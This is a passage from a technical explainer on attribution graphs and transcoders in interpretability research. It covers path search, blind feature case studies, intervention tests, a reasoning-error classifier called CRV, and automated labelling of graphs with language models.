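Path search answers a narrow question with the least compute. With N = 10 and L = 5, it traces back from at most 41 paths. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, where 88 features are active per token, a full graph for a ten-token prompt needs about 880 backward passes. But the graph includes every route between the features it expands, and its influence scores don't depend on any single path being strong.

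A short list of paths is also easier to read. Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand, and no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed. *DifFRACT* builds about 150 graphs and inspects only 50 to 100 nodes in each.

A researcher can use both forms. The exact search described earlier can find the strongest paths in the finished graph. The researcher can then trace an edge again, one head at a time, as the 2024 algorithm does, to see which attention heads carried the information along it.

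## Tests of whether the graphs describe the model

A path search and an influence matrix both produce a graph that seems to show how a model reached its answer. To trust the graph, a researcher needs to know whether its numbers add up, whether it correctly predicts the effects of changing the model's activations, and whether readers understand what its nodes stand for.

Checking that a graph's attributions sum correctly is the easiest test, but it shows very little about whether the graph describes the model. In Anthropic's graphs, the error nodes guarantee correct sums. Even when a graph has no error nodes and its attributions sum perfectly, its predictions can still be wrong.

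Feature B in the worked example reads the direction (1, 1). Suppose that training had produced a different feature, B*, with the encoder vector (2, 0) and the same decoder vector. The stream before layer 2 is (2, 2), so both features have activation 4 and T's value is 9 either way. But they divide the credit differently:

| | B, as in the model | B*, as in the transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from E | 1 | 2 |
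| Contribution from A | 3 | 2 |
| Activation | 4 | 4 |
| Value of T after removing A | 2 | 3 |

The graph with B* predicts that removing A will lower T from 9 to 3, but in the model T falls to 2. More training on similar inputs wouldn't expose the mistake, because multiplying the embedding by any positive number keeps the two coordinates of the stream before layer 2 equal, so B and B* still agree.

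A reader can also misinterpret a correct graph by giving a feature the wrong label. The numbers in the graph don't depend on the labels, so they can't be used to detect the mistake.

### Guessing what a feature does without reading the text

The 2024 evidence starts with the reader. Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small and tried to work out from circuits alone what each one responds to. Someone who reads the activating text first may look only for circuits that fit it. In these blind case studies, the researchers therefore followed three rules:

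1. They couldn't look at the tokens of any prompt, and referred to prompts and tokens only by number.
2. They could compute activations and circuits on those prompts.
3. They could use anything that depends only on weights, including de-embeddings.

The researchers concluded that feature 355 responds to semicolons in citations before they read the text of the prompts. Its activation exceeded 11 on 11 of 12,800 prompts, and they started from one of these. The search led to an open parenthesis at token 31, a surname feature at token 35, a year at token 36 and the semicolon at token 37. On a second prompt, one path led to a feature for words such as “Accessed” and “Springer”. When the researchers then read the text, they found that the first prompt contained “(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)” and that the other top examples also fit their conclusion.

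They had made one small mistake in concluding that token 35 was part of a surname. They had also found features for “P” at token 32 and “ck” at token 34, and the year was at token 36, so token 35 must be the comma after “Poeck”.

Those fragments also reveal a weakness in the rules. Layer-0 features mostly respond to single tokens, so a list of the active ones nearly spells out the prompt. In “restricted” studies, the researchers therefore stopped using any information about layer-0 features that depended on the prompt. The paper gives the number of studies as nine in one place and eight in another, but its full table lists nine, seven of them restricted:

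| Feature | Rules | Guess | What the top examples showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Blind | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 1447 | Restricted | The token “All” | The same | Success |
| 6569 | Restricted | “Told” or “said” in an interview | The same | Success |
| 4911 | Restricted | “Though” or “although” starting a clause | The same | Success |
| 6414 | Restricted | Mostly unclear, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
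| 235 | Blind | Past-tense synonyms of “to catch” | Only forms of “caught” | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Restricted | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Restricted | Phrases like “with a total estimated” | A local context feature | Failure |
| 9030 | Restricted | Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

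Five successes in nine is encouraging for random features, although the researchers judged their own guesses. One of the five was a correct prediction that a feature would be hard to interpret.

The failure on feature 479 is the most instructive. Only six prompts had activations above 10, and the researchers studied three of them. In all three, paths led to features for “estimated”, and one prompt seemed to end in “estimated yearly revenue”. Many of the strongest examples matched the researchers' guess, but many of the weaker ones looked quite different. The attributions may have been correct for all three prompts, and the mistake may have been to generalize from them.

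The case studies test the whole method, because a success requires the features, the attributions, the search and the reader's judgment all to work reasonably well. But they don't show how much the search contributed. For the "All" feature, a search was barely necessary, because the strongest component contributed 3.5 from the current token and nothing from earlier tokens contributed more than 0.23.

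Two follow-up checks show that a guess can be right even when the transcoders are inaccurate. Feature 355 had an activation of about 12 on a short citation. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, its activation fell to 4.9. For feature 235, they noticed that all the top examples used “caught” as a participle, and compared two sentences:

| Sentence | Original model | Earlier MLPs replaced by transcoders |
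|---|---|---|
| “He was caught” | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| “He caught the ball” | 0.81 | 9.00 |

The original activations differ by a factor of about 25, but with transcoders the factor is less than two. The transcoders had mostly missed the grammatical distinction, so a graph made from them couldn't fully explain it. Tracing paths through “was” did reveal some weak contributions from features for that word.

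### Keeping a few features of the greater-than circuit

In the other main test in the 2024 paper, GPT-2 small had to complete “The war lasted from 1737 to 17”. Earlier research had found that the layer-10 MLP is important for choosing a later year. Dunefsky and colleagues' path search found high attributions for layer-10 features, which received their input through head 1 of layer 9. This matched the earlier circuit, which is some evidence for the search, but they ran it on only one prompt and the circuit was already known.

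They then used all 100 start years from 1700 to 1799. For a start year ending in y, the score is:

probability difference = total probability of endings above y − total probability of the other endings

The researchers calculated the probabilities from the logits of the 100 two-digit endings alone and averaged the score over the prompts. They tested every number of units from 1 to 100, always keeping those whose activations varied most. On this score, the layer-10 transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons until the researchers added the 24th feature.

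A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the original performance, while it took many more neurons to do equally well. But the transcoder never recovered all of the original performance.

Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that the 24th feature hurts the score by raising the logits of all years about equally. But an equal rise can't change the score, because its probabilities depend only on differences between the year logits. The harm must come from something else, such as small differences in how much the feature raises each year's logit, an effect on layer 11, or the final LayerNorm, which shrinks differences between logits when a feature lengthens the residual stream vector.

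This experiment tests the features but provides almost no evidence about the search, because the researchers ranked the features by variance rather than by attribution or paths. Another result supports the pairwise weights. The layer-0 features with the largest weights to the important layer-10 features through head 1 of layer 9 had two-digit numbers among their top de-embeddings. Only 100 tokens in a vocabulary of more than 50,000 are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance.

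The result of a test can depend on how researchers handle the parts that a circuit omits. Suppose a circuit omits two features that contribute 3 and −3 to the target. Setting both to zero leaves the target unchanged, and removing a random selection of omitted features leaves it unchanged on average. But removing only the first lowers the target by 3. Adversarial masking searches for the combination of omitted parts whose removal changes the target most, so it can reveal a dependence that the other two tests miss.

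### Running the model on its transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of their 18-layer model with transcoders, left out the error terms, and let the model recompute its attention patterns as usual. The most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts.

The researchers sampled prompts at random but kept only those on which the original model was correct with less than 80% confidence, to exclude what they call "boring" tokens. Excluding easy tokens probably lowers the match rate, while requiring a correct answer may raise it, so it is hard to estimate the rate on ordinary text from this figure.

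The test measures only the transcoders, since it involves no graph, search or merging. Its result doesn't mean that half of all attribution graphs are wrong, because those graphs include error nodes. A matching token also doesn't prove that the transcoders computed it the same way as the model. B*, for example, gives T the right value every time.

### Changing a feature and watching what follows

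Interventions in the original model are a better test of the route. In a method they call constrained patching, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation, calculate how this changes the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers, and hold those outputs fixed. The layers after the range run normally, apart from the frozen attention patterns. The researchers avoid simply adding the feature's decoder vectors at every layer because this could count part of the effect twice, since the change at one layer may already cause part of the change at the next.

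They usually changed a group of similar features together, setting each to the negative of its original value. The results mostly agreed with the graphs:

- For the acronym “DAG”, suppressing the features for any one of the three words weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing either “Digital” or “Analytics” also weakened the “say DA_” features.
- For the sport that Michael Jordan plays, suppressing either the “Michael Jordan” or the “sport” features had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group. This fits a graph with two parallel paths.
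- For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the path for the last digit and left the path for the sum's size mostly intact. Claude 3.5 Haiku then confidently answered 98 instead of 95.

The answer 98 is consistent with the model keeping the first digit and computing the last from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not always what it would change to.

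Some interventions also had to be stronger than one might expect from the graph. Suppressing the "say _A" group at the standard strength had only a minor effect on the output, while suppressing it at five times that strength had a visible one. The group contains a single feature, compared with six for "say D_". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they often have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They also tried several layer ranges and typically used the one with the largest effect, which favors the graph. They describe this validation as very coarse.

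Part of each experiment is also almost guaranteed to succeed. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, a direct edge between two features is almost guaranteed to be correct, because the later feature's encoder reads the researcher's change directly. In the worked example, removing A from the real model lowers the reading of B* from 4 to 2, as the mistaken graph predicts. The mistake shows up only at the next step, where T falls to 2 instead of 3. The useful evidence therefore comes from effects at least two steps away from the change.

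#### Testing every feature in a graph

Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence over all paths predicted the change better than its direct contribution did, and its activation alone was the worst predictor.

This is their closest test of the merging step, because the features and edges are the same in both cases and only the method of adding them up differs. Counting indirect paths improved the predictions, which supports adding up paths of every length, but it doesn't show that a greedy search with a narrow beam would have found those paths. IPE's benchmark results test a search more directly, but with attention heads and whole MLPs as nodes.

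The correlation of 0.72 between influence and the effects of features on one another comes from similar experiments on 20 prompts. The researchers removed each feature over three layers, beginning with its own. Few pairs of features had a strong influence but no effect, or a weak influence but a large effect. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each effect. The correlation therefore doesn't test whether the graph correctly shows which features promote others and which suppress them.

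#### Comparing the two models' responses

In a broader experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared how the two models' activations responded. They changed earlier features, added encoder vectors to the residual stream, or added random vectors. They consider changing earlier features the closest of the three to what happens in normal use.

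One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the size of the true response, a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever its length. So most of the error at that layer seems to come from the prediction's direction rather than its size.

The errors grew over later layers. The direction got worse gradually, while the size could become drastically wrong. The successful case studies don't contradict this, because they mostly tested whether a group of features became stronger or weaker, which is much easier to predict.

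Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the response, and worse still at predicting its size after several layers. Separate transcoders for each layer predicted the direction about as well as cross-layer transcoders. They had a smaller squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest versions their errors then built up slightly faster.

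### Can a transcoder copy the output by a different mechanism?

These results bear on the main objection to the method, which is that transcoders are trained to produce the right MLP outputs on ordinary text, not to compute them the way the model does. In the toy network, B* has no reconstruction error on any input, yet it understates A's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues accept the general point, writing that a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function, which would then fail on unfamiliar inputs.

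The objection concerns errors that appear only when someone changes the model or gives it an unusual input. The Copenhagen and Denmark features, whose mutual reinforcement is missing from the cross-layer graph, may be an example. The “caught” feature isn't, because the transcoders' inaccuracy showed up directly in the activations.

Ameisen and colleagues give two reasons to hope the problem is limited. They train on a broad range of text, and they require the transcoder to reconstruct every layer's MLP output, not only the model's final answer. In the toy network, reconstructing every layer wouldn't rule out B*, since B* reproduces layer 2 perfectly, but broader data would if some inputs produced a stream with unequal coordinates before that layer. The reconstruction requirement is also weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because one early feature can write directly to many later layers and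 bypass the steps between them.

Researchers also check mechanisms afterward with interventions. This is the strongest answer to doubts about whether the graphs describe the model, but it covers only the mechanisms tested. A graph that hasn't been tested this way is best treated as a set of hypotheses, which is how Ameisen and colleagues describe their own graphs.

Given the results for larger dictionaries, better reconstruction alone probably won't solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training transcoders directly to respond to changes as the model does. Arora and colleagues instead trace the model's own neurons. This avoids the risk that a trained substitute reproduces the MLP's output through a different mechanism, but freezing attention patterns and gating factors can still lead to wrong predictions.

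### Finding faulty reasoning steps

If graphs describe a model's computation, they might look different when the computation goes wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which wrote out its reasoning step by step. The paper's method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds a graph for each step and reduces it to a fixed list of statistics, such as the number of active features, their average influence and the density of the graph. A classifier then learns to predict from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

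The paper describes its method as the greedy path search from 2024, but according to a footnote, the graphs come from the circuit-tracer library, which computes edges first and prunes afterward. If the footnote is right, the results are evidence about this later kind of attribution graph, not about the path search.

Zhao and colleagues used two synthetic tasks and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random wrong step gets a higher error score than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%:

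| Task | CRV | Best other method | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

CRV was the most accurate method on all three tasks. The other methods used the model's output probabilities or hidden states instead of a graph. But the last column shows how many false alarms CRV would raise in practice, and Zhao and colleagues say it requires too much computation to be a practical checker. The patterns also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, the classifier scored 57.0% on GSM8K, and after training on GSM8K, it scored 45.8% on logical expressions, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy.

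A classifier can succeed without the graph's edges being right, as long as something in the statistics differs between correct and wrong steps. To see which statistics mattered for arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues left out one group at a time:

| Statistics left out | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| Density and connectivity of the graph | 90.9% |
| Size of the graph, output probability and entropy | 89.6% |
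| Activations and influence of the features | 88.3% |

The statistics that describe how the nodes connect mattered least. Output probability and entropy don't need a graph. The influence scores depend on the edges, but the experiment grouped them with plain activations, so it didn't measure their separate contribution. The CRV results are therefore better evidence that transcoder features carry information about errors than that the paths between them are correct.

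The researchers also corrected individual mistakes. For (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 instead of adding it, which gave 98. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers used the graph to find a strongly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These examples show that the features affect the answer. But a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so the first example is little evidence that longer paths in the graph describe the model.

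### Letting a language model label the graph

Labelling a graph by hand can take one to two hours, which limits how many graphs researchers can study. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to label them instead. The model describes each feature from five example texts and the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or drops groups. Labelling a graph of about 80 nodes this way costs a few cents.

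One test used 100 questions that require an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model first has to recall Texas. The graphs came from Gemma 2 2B, and GPT-5 mini grouped their features. It produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two others, the relevant features were in the graph but GPT-5 mini didn't group them, and in the last, the pruned graph had no such features.

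These numbers are good evidence for the pruning, which preserved the intermediate step in 99 of 100 cases while keeping only about 40 to 80 nodes per graph. The procedure doesn't test the edges, because it ignores the connections between features, as well as the features' layers and token positions.

GPT-5 mini may also have used its own knowledge. It was given the question and Gemma's three most likely answers, so it could have inferred that Texas links Dallas to Austin and looked for features that fit. Patel and colleagues tested whether the groups mattered by changing them in the model. Setting a group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activations raised it, even on questions that Gemma had initially got wrong. The groups are therefore unlikely to be inventions, though some of their features may still be mislabeled.

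They also compared the automatic groups with those in 15 graphs that people had labelled. In one test, a language model read the description of a group and had to pick out its one member from ten features. In the other, it had to pick out the five texts that activate a member of the group from a set of ten:

| Groups made by | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
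| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. On actual texts, the automatic and human groups did about equally well. Neither test measures whether a group helps explain the model's answer, and a group can be easy to recognize but too broad. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found that the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure known from other research.

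A feature can be too narrow for a simple label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with “during”, and no single feature was active on all twelve. Labeling a feature “say during” can therefore describe its effect correctly but wrongly suggest that it is active whenever the model outputs “during”.

Automatic labels are probably most useful for finding graphs worth a closer look. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model select ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma continued “Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North” with “Fork”. The graph contained several groups related to rivers, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and Gemma went on to write “Fork of the Flathead River”. The researchers suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. But “North Fork” is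 a common river name, so river features could promote “Fork” without any plan for the words after it. Researchers could test for a plan by suppressing those features once Gemma has written “Fork” and seeing whether it still names a river.
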